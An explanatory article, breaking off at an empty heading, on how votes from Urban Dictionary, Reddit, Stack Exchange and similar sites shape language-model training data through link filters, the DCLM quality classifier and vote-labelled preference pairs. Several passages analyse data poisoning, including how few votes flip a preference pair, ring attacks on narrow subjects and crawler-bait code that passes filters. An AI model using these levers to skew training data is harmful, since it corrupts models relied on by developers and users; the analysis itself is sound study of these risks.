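# Crowd-voted reference sites as AI training data, and what coordinated voting can do to them

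## What are crowd-voted reference sites, and how does their text reach a model?

Crowd-voted reference sites are websites where users submit entries and other users rank them by voting. An entry can be a definition of a slang word, an answer to a programming question or an opinion of a vacuum cleaner. Examples include Urban Dictionary, the Stack Exchange network, Reddit and Quora. Volunteers also write wikis such as Wikipedia and Wiktionary, but they police the text mainly by editing it or restoring an earlier version.

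Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text, and these sites hold a great deal of it. On an earnings call in July 2026, Reddit (2026) said its site held 26 billion posts and comments. Developers take the text, and some also use the votes as a readily available sign of which writing people liked. A person who adds an entry or votes on one therefore has some influence, usually tiny, over a model's training data.

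### Who writes, who votes and what a vote does

Most of these sites reduce votes to a score, calculated as upvotes minus downvotes or some variant of that. Reddit users call this score karma, a word the site also uses for an account's running total. Ten upvotes and no downvotes give the same score as 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes, so the score doesn't show how many people voted or how divided they were.

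Urban Dictionary, which Aaron Peckham founded in 1999, is the simplest case. Users submit a word with a definition and an example, other users vote the definition up or down, and the votes determine the order of competing definitions for that word. Nguyen, McGillivray and Yasseri (2017), in *Emo, Love, and God*, analysed every entry from December 1999 to July 2016, about 2.66 million definitions under 1.62 million headwords. "Emo" had 1,204 definitions and "love" had 1,140, but most headwords had only one, which comes top whatever its score. Voters also get almost no guidance on what makes a good definition. A bad score does not by itself remove a definition, and the collection included some with more than ten times as many downvotes as upvotes.

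On question-and-answer sites, votes mostly determine which answer a reader sees first. Stack Exchange is a network of these sites, each on one subject. The best known is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Anyone can register and answer, but the network has long tied voting rights to reputation, the points an account earns when other users upvote its posts. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators set local rules and remove posts. In most subreddits, any account can post, comment and vote. Votes help decide which posts rise within a subreddit and which comments appear at the top beneath a post. Many people use old Reddit threads for reference, though few would call the site a reference work. Quora also lets users vote answers up and down, but it uses other signals to rank them too, so a reader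 cannot work out the order from the vote counts.

Wikipedia hardly uses this kind of voting. According to its essay on deletion and deletionism, any user with a fully activated account can create a page, but removing one generally requires a group discussion. The discussion typically lasts seven days, and then an editor judges whether the participants have reached a consensus. Under Wikipedia's deletion policy, administrators have the power to delete pages, and they must follow written rules and that consensus.

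Wiktionary, a wiki dictionary, shows how much such rules change the contents. Each page has a talk page for settling disputes, and editors remove words that aren't in reasonably wide use. Nguyen and colleagues compared its headwords with Urban Dictionary's and found about 1.7 million that appeared only in Urban Dictionary. Most of these had just one entry, and the figure fell to about 221,000 when the researchers counted only Urban Dictionary headwords with at least two.

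A few wikis let votes decide which pages are kept. The SCP Foundation wiki hosts collaborative fiction written as the files of an imaginary organisation that locks up monsters and strange objects. Its staff mostly delete works whose rating has fallen to −10. A staff draft, *Deletions Overhaul (05)*, which is not active policy, would require three staff members to witness each deletion. A timer would also have to run out, unless the score was already below −20. Staff would disregard votes from a page's authors and from deleted accounts, so a page at −10 with two downvotes from deleted accounts would count as −8 and stay. They would have to make this correction wherever they found evidence of a downvote brigade. Brigading means that a group organised in one place acts together on another, by voting, posting or editing.

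A program that copies Urban Dictionary can pick up heavily downvoted definitions along with popular ones. On the SCP wiki, a page with enough downvotes is removed, so a program that copies the site afterwards will miss it.

### From a page to a model

A developer can get a site's text by crawling the site, using a snapshot or licensing the text. In a crawl, a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. A snapshot is a dated copy of a whole site, made by the site itself or by an outsider. For example, outsiders have made a code repository called *urban dictionary dictionary*, which contains all of Urban Dictionary's entry names as of December 2022, around 2.7 million, and a dataset called *secure contain protect*, which holds pages of the SCP wiki from June 2026, with their authors. Deleting text from a site does not remove it from copies that someone has already saved.

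A licence is a contract under which the site itself supplies the text, often in a cleaner form and with data that a crawler would miss. Licences may matter more as the open web shrinks. Reddit has moved to show its posts only to logged-in users, and ykevinzhang (2026) treats this as part of a wider turn towards closed sites in *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*. An ordinary crawler can't get past a login page, so a developer without a licence would have to work from older copies.

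Raw pages are mostly clutter. Extraction software strips out menus, advertisements and code, but it often removes the vote counts too, or leaves them in the text as unlabeled numbers. Developers then filter out duplicates and spam. Many also use a quality classifier, a small program that scores pages by how closely they resemble chosen good examples, so that low-scoring pages can be removed. Some developers base these filters on votes. The remaining text is the corpus, which the model trains on. Survival here means the chance that text placed on a page is still there after crawling, extraction and filtering.

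Developers also choose how much of each source to use in training. A site's source weight is its share of the training text divided by its share of the corpus. If a site supplies 1% of the corpus but 3% of the training text, because the developer repeats it, its source weight is 3. A weight below 1 means that the site makes up a smaller share of the training text than of the corpus.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the text that actually follows a little more probable. Over very many repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, opinions and slang this way. The procedure does not separate true sentences from false ones, except that other text may agree or disagree with them.

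After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. They often call everything after pretraining "post-training". Some of the examples are preference pairs, which are two answers to the same question with one marked as better. Training on these pairs teaches the model to favor answers like the better ones. A site where users have already voted on rival answers to the same question can supply such pairs almost ready-made.

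Retrieval, which the industry also calls grounding, involves no training. When a user asks a question, the system looks up pages and gives the model passages from them to use in writing its answer. A change to a page can affect answers as soon as the system fetches the new version, and deleting the page can end the effect just as quickly. Text used in training takes longer to affect a model's answers, and its effect is harder to remove because deleting the page doesn't change the model's parameters.

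One site can supply text for all of these stages. On the July call, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors that Reddit's content is used in training, post-training "to teach models how to talk", grounding and search indexes.

### The trade in the text

In February 2024 Reddit licensed its content to Google for $60 million a year, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). That May, Reddit agreed to let OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, display its content and train on it for an undisclosed sum, Fortune (2024) reported from the companies' joint statement. OpenAI still had the right to train on the content in July 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

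Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. The company's "other revenue", which includes licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall at 130.3m* (Rijo, 2026). This was up 35% from a year earlier but only about 5% of total revenue.

It is unclear how long the present licences will last. In its annual filing, Reddit (2026) put the revenue still to come from its long contracts, mainly content licences, at $143.7 million at the end of 2025. It expected $118.9 million of that in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027. That drop fits the timing an analyst mentioned on the July call, with renewals due early in the year. Reddit and Google had been in early talks about a successor agreement since at least September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). Ten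 months later, another analyst asked Huffman whether he could imagine not licensing data to Google and OpenAI in 2027, and he said the range of outcomes was wide. Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced no new licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

On its *Data Licensing* page, Urban Dictionary offers millions of definitions for training and fine-tuning language models and for retrieval. Each comes with its author, timestamp, vote counts and rank in the community. Customers can get a one-time copy, scheduled updates or a live feed of new definitions, edits, votes and searches. The company also offers scores from an automated system that rates every entry in 13 categories of brand safety, or roughly how risky it would be for an advertiser to appear beside the entry.

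Urban Dictionary's sales pitch is that a model trained on this material will know current slang and that a model without it will not. The second claim is doubtful, since people use the same words all over social media. A 2020 paper, *Urban Dictionary Embeddings for Slang NLP Applications*, gives some support to the first. It introduced word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for the meanings of words) trained on the dictionary's text. These were trained on at most a tenth as much text as most popular embeddings, yet they performed well on general tests and improved programs for detecting sentiment and sarcasm. Those programs were far simpler than a present-day language model, which has usually been trained on a good deal of slang already. The page names no buyers, so it gives no evidence that any developer has trained a model on Urban Dictionary's vote counts.

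Anyone can reuse Wikipedia's text for free under an open licence, but companies pay for fast and reliable access to it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates Wikipedia, sells this access through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, which TechInformed contrasts with ad hoc scraping. Customers can request the latest version of a single article, download an hourly refreshed snapshot of a whole language edition, or receive edits as they happen. In Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026), the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller firms. It called Wikipedia one of the highest-quality datasets for training language models, but did not specify which partners train on the text and which only look articles up.

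### Three separate problems

Text from these sites can mislead a model in more than one way, and a cure for one fault may leave the others untouched.

An entry may be accurate even when its score reflects manipulation by a brigade or a voting ring (a set of accounts that repeatedly upvote one another). This affects a model mainly when a developer or search system uses the score to choose text. Urban Dictionary suspended voting for part of 2025 because of manipulation (Urban Dictionary, 2025).

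An invented entry is a definition, answer or article that describes something that does not exist, or a usage that nobody has, so the fault is in the text itself. Nguyen and colleagues found one for "Emptybottleaphobia". A Google search for the word in February 2018 returned 14 results, all containing the Urban Dictionary definition. A crawler that saved those pages would have collected 14 pages that appear to show a real word, even if no one had voted dishonestly. Most such entries are probably jokes. Placing text where developers will train on it, in order to change what a model says or does, is called data poisoning, and the training procedure has no way to distinguish it from a joke.

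The remaining problem arises even when everyone votes honestly. The voters are whoever visited the site, and they may share an age group, a country, a profession or a sense of humour that most speakers of the language do not. One Urban Dictionary entry defines "selfie" as "The beginning of the end of intelligent civilization." Someone who finds that funny can upvote it in good faith, and if enough visitors do the same, it will outrank an entry that plainly defines a selfie as a photograph a person takes of themselves. Checks for bots and invented words would not catch this, because the voters are real people and "selfie" is a real word.

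## How do votes decide what a model is trained on?

Developers have used votes to choose training data in three main ways. They have collected web pages whose links Reddit users upvoted. They have trained a quality classifier partly on top-scoring Reddit answers and used it to pick pages from the rest of the web. They have also paired answers to the same question and used the votes to label one as better. The model trains on the text that votes helped select or on these labels.

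In each case, a few votes can decide what happens to one page, one thread or one pair of answers, but there is little evidence on whether they can noticeably change the finished model.

### Pages linked from Reddit

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 after training it on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages that Radford, Wu and colleagues describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. OpenAI needed around 40 gigabytes of good text. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, held far more, but its quality was unreliable, and paying people to sort it would have been expensive.

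Reddit votes helped determine which web pages OpenAI collected. According to the documentation of OpenWebText2, a later open version of the collection, OpenAI took the address of every page linked in a Reddit post up to December 2017 if the post had a score of at least 3. It dropped repeated addresses and left out Wikipedia, of which it had a separate copy. Then it removed duplicate text and non-English pages, using rules it did not publish. According to the repository copy *gpt 2*, OpenAI chose the threshold because a score of 3 was a rough sign that other users had found the link interesting, "whether educational or funny".

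Reddit users voted on posts, but OpenAI trained on the pages the posts linked to. People could upvote a funny title without opening the page, and a good article that nobody noticed would be left out. Extra votes above the threshold made no difference, so a page with a score of 30,000 was treated the same as one with a score of 3.

A single upvote, in any subreddit, could qualify a page that was at 2, though that page would still have been a tiny part of the whole. OpenAI never published WebText, but Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen rebuilt it as OpenWebTextCorpus, which has 8,013,769 documents.

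OpenWebText2 kept the threshold of 3 for its ready-to-use version, and added later posts and other languages. A raw version included every scraped page with its Reddit data, so developers could choose a stricter cut-off or none.

### A classifier trained on top-scoring answers

A link filter can find only pages that somebody has posted to Reddit, but a quality classifier can score any page by comparing it with good examples that a developer supplies. For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the good examples, so votes on links were already affecting the choice of pages that no Reddit user had posted.

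Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried different examples in *DataComp-LM*. DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a public testbed for training data. Everyone who uses it trains the same kind of model with the same settings and changes only the text, so a better result can be attributed to better text. The raw material is 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 200 billion Common Crawl documents.

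The classifier was fastText, a small program that needs little computing power. It stores a list of numbers for each word and, in DCLM's version, for each pair of neighbouring words. To score a page, it averages the lists for all the words and pairs on the page and converts the result into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples. The score doesn't depend on word order beyond neighbouring pairs or on whether what the page says is true.

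Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 400,000 examples. The 200,000 negative examples were a random sample of web pages that had already passed some basic filters, so they weren't especially bad. Half of the 200,000 positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, or ELI5, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations.

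The researchers used votes twice to choose the ELI5 examples. First, they kept a thread only if the question scored at least 0, the best comment scored at least 5 and there were at least three comments. They then paired the question with its top-scoring answer and discarded the others, taking the longest answer if there was a tie. If the two best answers in a thread scored 41 and 39, the classifier would learn from the first, but three more upvotes for the second would make it learn from that one instead.

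Finally, the researchers used the classifier to score the text of every page in the pool and kept the top 10%. Users' votes played no part at this stage, even for pages from Stack Overflow.

### What the classifier gained from the votes

Li and colleagues tested how much the positive examples mattered by training several classifiers, then training a language model on the data each one kept. Each language model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens. The main measure was CORE, an average over 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The table also gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

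| Positive examples for the classifier | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (as for GPT-3) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The row without a classifier comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, with the same settings. By that comparison, a classifier trained on the wrong examples did worse on CORE than no classifier. Stricter filtering also helped. Keeping the top 15% of pages lowered the best CORE score to 39.8, and keeping the top 20% lowered it to 38.7.

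The experiment doesn't show that Reddit's voters were responsible for the 41.0. It included no classifier whose positive examples came only from ELI5, so the gain could have come mostly from the synthetic instructions. It also didn't include a version with low-scoring ELI5 answers in place of the top ones, which would have shown what the votes added because the questions and general style would have stayed the same.

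OpenWebText2, in the bottom row of the table, consists entirely of pages that passed a vote threshold, yet it also did worst on CORE. Format seems a likelier explanation for the scores than votes. OpenHermes and ELI5 consist of requests followed by direct responses, while OpenWebText2 and Wikipedia mostly don't, and Li and colleagues say they combined OpenHermes and ELI5 because they wanted text in the form of instructions, questions and answers. Other signs of approval didn't do especially well in their tests either. Choosing pages that many other sites link to gave slightly worse results than no such selection, and they found human judgments of quality of limited value in picking training text.

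The method spread anyway because it produced good results. A model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on DCLM's filtered text with some added code and mathematics, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. Another large training set, described in *GneissWeb* (2025), uses DCLM's classifier as one of its two fastText filters. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier as widely used for filtering Common Crawl.

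Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, has its own classifier, trained on data similar to DCLM's. Its developers kept OpenHermes and ELI5 as positive examples and added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They credit the ELI5 posts to a collection from 2019, so DCLM's exact score thresholds may not apply to those posts. They sorted pages into 24 topics, used the classifier to divide each topic into 20 quality bands, and decided how much of each band to use, rather than keeping the top 10% of all pages.

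### Which sites gain from it

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, looked at where the selected text came from. They took two samples from the pool of web pages that Li and colleagues had prepared, one random and one filtered with DCLM's classifier, and listed the 15 largest sites in each by share of characters. Some of the results are below. The smallest share in the random sample's list was 0.06%, so any site missing from that list had about 0.06% or less.

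| Site | Random sample | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| physicsforums.com | 0.06% or less | 0.59% |
| math.stackexchange.com | 0.06% or less | 0.56% |
| reddit.com | 0.06% or less | 0.53% |
| slashdot.org | 0.06% or less | 0.47% |
| stackoverflow.com | 0.06% or less | 0.46% |
| en.wikipedia.org | 0.36% | 0.44% |
| news.ycombinator.com (Hacker News) | 0.06% or less | 0.31% |
| everything2.com | 0.06% or less | 0.27% |

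Slashdot and Hacker News are technology news sites with long comment threads, and Everything2 is a collection of articles by its users. All three let users rate what others write. Stack Exchange's physics and programmers' sites also entered the top 15, which makes eight crowd-voted sites. Together, the eight supplied about 3.3% of the filtered text. None of them was on the random sample's list.

For Reddit, the change amounts to a source weight of at least 8 or so, compared with about 1.2 for Wikipedia. Reddit's weight followed from the choice of positive examples rather than from anyone setting it, and a developer who used the classifier without checking the sites might not know about it.

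The same paper shows which words were responsible. A fastText classifier is simple enough that researchers can measure how much each word changes a page's score. The 15 words and symbols with the highest positive weights included "Why" (672), "Answer:" (620), "Question:" (448) and "ELI5" (419). Reddit users put "ELI5" at the start of their questions, so the classifier learned to treat the subreddit's name as a sign of quality. Other high weights, such as those for "assistant." and "Generate", presumably came from the synthetic instructions.

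Some ordinary forum words had large negative weights, including "Comment" (−466) and "Posted" (−450). Li and colleagues built the ELI5 examples from just a question and an answer, without the labels and buttons that surround them on a web page. The random web pages would often have contained such labels, which probably explains the negative weights. A forum page's questions and answers can therefore raise its score while its layout text lowers it, so the score also depends on how much of the layout is left after extraction.

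Five news sites in the random sample's top 15, including the Guardian and the New York Times, are missing from the filtered list. Their share didn't necessarily fall. The last site on the filtered list had 0.23%, so a news site could have gained a little and still missed the list. But other work suggests that the filter is biased against some material. Ma and colleagues found that it kept too little text about code, and that models trained on the result were worse at programming. That is a little surprising, given how well Stack Overflow did.

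Filters that check form can also let through material that is wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested code from a service that feeds deliberate errors to crawlers. About two-thirds of the samples had defects, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public set of code filters, close to the 95.0% for real source code. Neither those filters nor DCLM's classifier checks whether the content is correct.

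A filter can work well, and even favour some of these sites, without relying on votes. Shum and colleagues built a fastText classifier, PreSelect, using no votes to choose its examples. They chose pages on which existing models' prediction errors best matched the models' ranking on standard tests. In a comparison using models with 1 billion parameters, those trained on PreSelect's text averaged 33.4 on tests, against 31.2 for DCLM's text and 28.1 for a random sample. Stack Overflow and Slashdot also made PreSelect's top 15, but Reddit did not, and Wikipedia rose to 3.12% of the text. So some of these sites probably contain text that is useful for training regardless of how anyone voted, while Reddit's rise depends more on DCLM's particular examples.

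### Pairs of answers ranked by votes

Preference pairs use votes more directly. Paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive, and voters on question-and-answer sites do it for free.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange's public data. They first gave each answer a number, which will be called a grade here to keep it apart from the site's own score:

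grade = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote count got a grade of −1, so "upvotes" here must mean upvotes minus downvotes. Because of the logarithm, each grade takes roughly twice as many votes as the one before. The grades for answers that were not accepted are as follows.

| Upvotes | Grade |
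|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 |
| 22 to 44 | 5 |

The researchers then picked two answers to the same question with different grades and marked the higher-graded one as better. If all the answers to a question had the same grade, they skipped that question.

For example, a question might have two answers, neither of them accepted. The first has 3 upvotes and a grade of 2, and the second has 7 upvotes and a grade of 3, so the training data labels the second answer as better. Two more upvotes would bring the first answer to 5 and a grade of 3, and the pair would drop out of the data because the grades tie. Eight more upvotes instead of two would bring it to 11 and a grade of 4, and the data would label the first answer as better.

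If the asker had accepted the answer with 3 upvotes, the two answers would have tied from the start. The asker's acceptance is worth two upvotes in this range, and it can be worth dozens for a popular answer.

The researchers also made 1.1 million pairs from Reddit, using a simpler rule. They paired comment threads that differed only in the last comment and marked the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. The rule used no logarithm and required no minimum gap, so one vote could decide a pair. They used only subreddits they thought had good data, including r/explainlikeimfive, r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, and removed deleted comments and those by bots.

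Wikipedia has no such votes, so the researchers used its edit history instead. When an editor had reversed a change as suspected vandalism, the researchers marked the restored text as better than the text it replaced. This gave them another 1.4 million pairs, each decided by a single editor's revert.

For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), including the Qwen team at Alibaba, made about 15 million answer pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on them. They labelled each pair by the plain difference in net votes, counting acceptance as one extra upvote. In the example above, four more upvotes for the first answer would produce a tie under this rule, and five would reverse the label.

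These pairs train a preference model, a separate model that scores how good each answer is. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the model estimates the probability that people prefer A as 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. Training raises the probability the model gives to the answer labeled "better". Developers can then train a chatbot by rewarding it for answers that the preference model scores highly. Wang and colleagues did this with Alibaba's own models, after further training on pairs that people or other models had judged, and reported improvements of 4% to 8% on the company's internal tests.

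Some sites' votes made better training labels than others. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored 84.4 on RewardBench, which tests whether a preference model can pick out the better answer. Models trained on Reddit and Quora votes scored 77.0 and 69.0. The Stack Exchange model also scored highest on the other four tests. However, the sites differed in their questions and answers as well as their votes.

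### Do narrow margins make bad labels?

A sensible precaution would be to discard pairs of answers separated by only a vote or two, since these are the easiest to flip and perhaps the least reliable even without cheating. To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted their Stack Exchange pairs by the gap in votes and trained a model on each group.

| Test | Gap of 1–2 votes | Gap of 3–5 | Gap of 6–10 | Gap of 11 or more |
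|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| PPE-Human | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |

The rows are five tests of preference models. Wang and colleagues concluded that the gap makes no real difference. That is a little too strong for RewardBench, where the closest pairs scored about five points lower than the most lopsided ones, but on RM-Bench they scored about four points higher. Across all five tests, the two groups averaged 70.3 and 70.7.

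A developer who relies on this result has little reason to discard close pairs. Doing so would also remove a lot of data, since most answers on Stack Exchange have fewer than 10 upvotes and many have none. These close pairs are also the ones that a small group of voters could most easily reverse.

The experiment used whatever votes Stack Exchange users had cast. Honest mistakes in close pairs probably vary in what they favour and partly cancel out. A voting ring's changes would all favour the same product, person or claim, so the result is weak evidence that a model could withstand them.

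### How much could a few votes change?

Swapping the top answer in one ELI5 thread for the runner-up would almost certainly change DCLM's classifier very little. The thread is only one of 200,000 positive examples, and the runner-up answers the same question, probably in much the same style. To control even 1% of the positive examples, a group would have to manipulate 2,000 of the chosen threads.

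Unusual words might be an exception. While a common word gets its weight from thousands of examples, a word that occurs only in a single positive example gets its weight from that example alone. In principle, a manipulated thread containing an invented word could raise the scores of other pages that use it. The effect would usually be small, because fastText averages over all the words on a page.

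Timing also limits what voters can do. Li and colleagues have released their classifier, and developers who reuse it get weights learned from threads posted before it was trained. New votes on ELI5 can't change those weights and could affect only a classifier trained later on a fresh copy of the subreddit.

A preference pair seems much more exposed to voting than a thread in DCLM, since two votes can remove the pair and eight can reverse it. But each pair is a smaller part of the data, so changing one can have almost no influence on the model. A thread is one of 200,000 positive examples in DCLM, while a pair is one of 5.8 million in the Stack Exchange data of Askell and colleagues and one of about 15 million in that of Wang and colleagues.

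A wrong label does count for more than a right one when the model already favours the better answer. In the formula above, each pair pushes the model with a strength proportional to the probability it gives the answer labelled "worse". Suppose the model gives the better answer 88% probability. A correct label then pushes with a strength of 0.12, because there is little left to learn, while a reversed label pushes the other way with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as hard. Even so, Wang and colleagues averaged 10,000 pairs in each training step and used each pair only once, so the other 9,999 would normally outweigh one reversed label.

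Coordinated voting would have a better chance on a narrow subject. If a ring reversed most of the pairs about one little-used programming library, there would be few honest pairs about that library to counteract them. But one finding suggests that even this might not work very well. Wang and colleagues trained a model only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site, and it did about as well on general tests as a model trained on pairs from the whole network. Much of what a preference model learns from votes apparently applies across subjects, and may have more to do with whether an answer is clear and complete. General tests would not show a bias about one library, though.

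No one appears to have published a test of what a quality classifier keeps after its positive examples have been tampered with. Li and colleagues swapped entire sets of examples, which shows that the choice of set matters but not what a few hundred bad threads within a set would do.

There is somewhat more evidence about preference data. Zhang and colleagues list training from human feedback among the methods that earlier researchers have successfully poisoned, although planting bad preference data is not the same as getting it there through votes on a public site. Askell and colleagues ran an experiment for a different purpose that shows what bad preference data can do. They put 676 meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order, scrambled it with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and trained models on pairs in which the symbol that came earlier in the scrambled order was labelled "better". Then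 they trained each model further on pairs from the original order. The more scrambled the first set of pairs had been, the more examples a model needed to learn the original order, and beyond a certain point it did worse than a model that had skipped the first stage. Enough bad preference labels can therefore do lasting harm, but the swaps were random and the worst case was close to a complete reshuffle, which is far more than a voting ring could manage across Stack Exchange.

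## What do votes measure when nobody is cheating?

The number of honest votes an entry gets depends on how many people saw it as well as on what they thought of it. These effects are hard to separate because a site that lists high-scoring entries first gives them more readers, who then cast more votes. Scores distinguish the most popular entries from the least popular fairly well, but they are much less reliable for ranking entries of similar popularity. On technical questions, a high score can be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct.

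### What Urban Dictionary's voters prefer

Nguyen and colleagues found that Urban Dictionary definitions with many upvotes usually had many downvotes too. This suggests that the number of votes depended more on visibility than on quality, because if votes mainly reflected quality, definitions with many upvotes would have few downvotes.

Subtracting downvotes from upvotes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two definitions each get 60% upvotes and 40% downvotes. If 100 people vote on the first, its score is 20, and if 1,000 people vote on the second, its score is 200.

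To find out what voters preferred, the researchers paid people to judge a sample of definitions. To keep headwords with a single entry from dominating the sample, they grouped headwords by number of entries (1, 2–3, 4–7, and so on) and randomly took at most 200 from each of the 11 groups. For each headword, they took the two highest-scoring definitions and one other at random, or all of them if there were fewer than three. This produced 4,465 definitions.

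The judges classed 16.4% of these as proper nouns, such as the names of people or places. That figure may not hold for the whole dictionary, because the sampling deliberately favoured headwords with many entries.

Three people judged each definition, and the majority answer counted. One question was whether they already knew the word in that sense. Few people would know "coffee" as "a person who is coughed upon", for example. In a separate task, five people ranked the three definitions of a headword by offensiveness. The researchers reported these rankings on a scale from 1 (least offensive) to 3 (most offensive). The results below cover 2,991 definitions and exclude proper nouns and pure opinions.

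| | Top-ranked | Second-ranked | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judges did not know the meaning | 79.9% | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| Suitable for formal conversation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| Average offensiveness rank | 1.950 | 1.966 | 2.107 |

Voters slightly preferred familiar meanings and less offensive definitions. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in formality was not. If voters had cared only about avoiding offence, the top definitions would have averaged close to 1 on the offensiveness scale and the random ones close to 3, a gap of about 2. The actual gap was 0.157, less than a tenth of that. The scale also compares definitions only with their rivals, so a top definition could still be very offensive if the others were worse.

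Votes did even less to separate meanings from opinions, such as the definition of beer as "Possibly the best thing ever to be invented ever." Among words other than proper nouns, 9.4% of top-ranked definitions were pure opinion, compared with 8.4% of randomly chosen ones.

The judges often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same answer about familiarity 71% of the time, compared with about 64% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for familiarity and 0.38 for whether a word was a proper noun. Some disagreement is natural, since people know different slang. Random errors in the answers would tend to shrink the differences between columns, so voters may favour familiar meanings a little more than the table suggests. A meaning unfamiliar to three paid judges can still be in real use, and nobody checked whether the definitions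 were accurate.

### How early votes snowball

An entry with a high score could keep gaining votes because of the score or because the entry is good. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (*Social influence bias*, 2013) ran a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They gave some new comments an arbitrary upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

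The single upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. The downvotes had no such lasting effect because other users tended to correct them with upvotes. The upward effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. It may therefore be weaker on a programming site, though the experiment didn't test one.

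That site listed comments by date, so the extra upvote didn't move a comment up the page. On most crowd-voted sites it would, and votes can then compound through visibility as well. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula by which Reddit ranked posts within a subreddit at the time. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, it was:

rank value = log(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes / 750)

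With a base-10 logarithm, an upvote that takes a new post's score from 1 to 2 raises its ranking as much as being almost four hours younger would. An upvote on a post with a score of 100 has the same effect as about three minutes. An early vote therefore moves a post to where more people can see it and some of them vote too, while a post without early votes sinks as it ages, perhaps before many people have had a chance to judge it.

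*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) measured the effect on Reddit itself. Between September 2013 and January 2014, the researchers' program randomly gave posts and comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, up to an hour after selecting them. Four days later, it recorded their scores, and the researchers subtracted the program's own votes.

Across the 93,019 posts, one early upvote raised a post's final score by 11.02% on average, and one early downvote lowered it by 5.15%. An upvoted post was also 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. But most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, so an early upvote usually didn't lead to a high score.

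Comments reacted differently from those in the earlier experiment. A downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37.4% on average, while an upvote produced no significant average gain. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single downvote could hide a comment from most of the people who might have corrected the vote. But the comment results are less trustworthy than the post results. The program was meant to assign each treatment equally often, yet the groups had 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce such uneven groups, so some comments may have dropped out of the data in a way that wasn't random.

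Luck in where an item first appears can affect its final score more than a single vote does. Stoddard studied articles that entered the main ranking of Hacker News with exactly three upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. Their starting page depended on the other articles ranked at the time. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

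Stoddard also describes MusicLab, an older experiment that shows how this affects a whole ranking. Its researchers divided visitors to a music site into separate "worlds", each with its own download counts, and listed songs by their popularity in that world. Some songs led in one world and did poorly in another. The best songs, as measured in a control world that listed songs in random order, were more popular on average, but only the very best and very worst kept about the same popularity from world to world.

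### The answer at the top of the page

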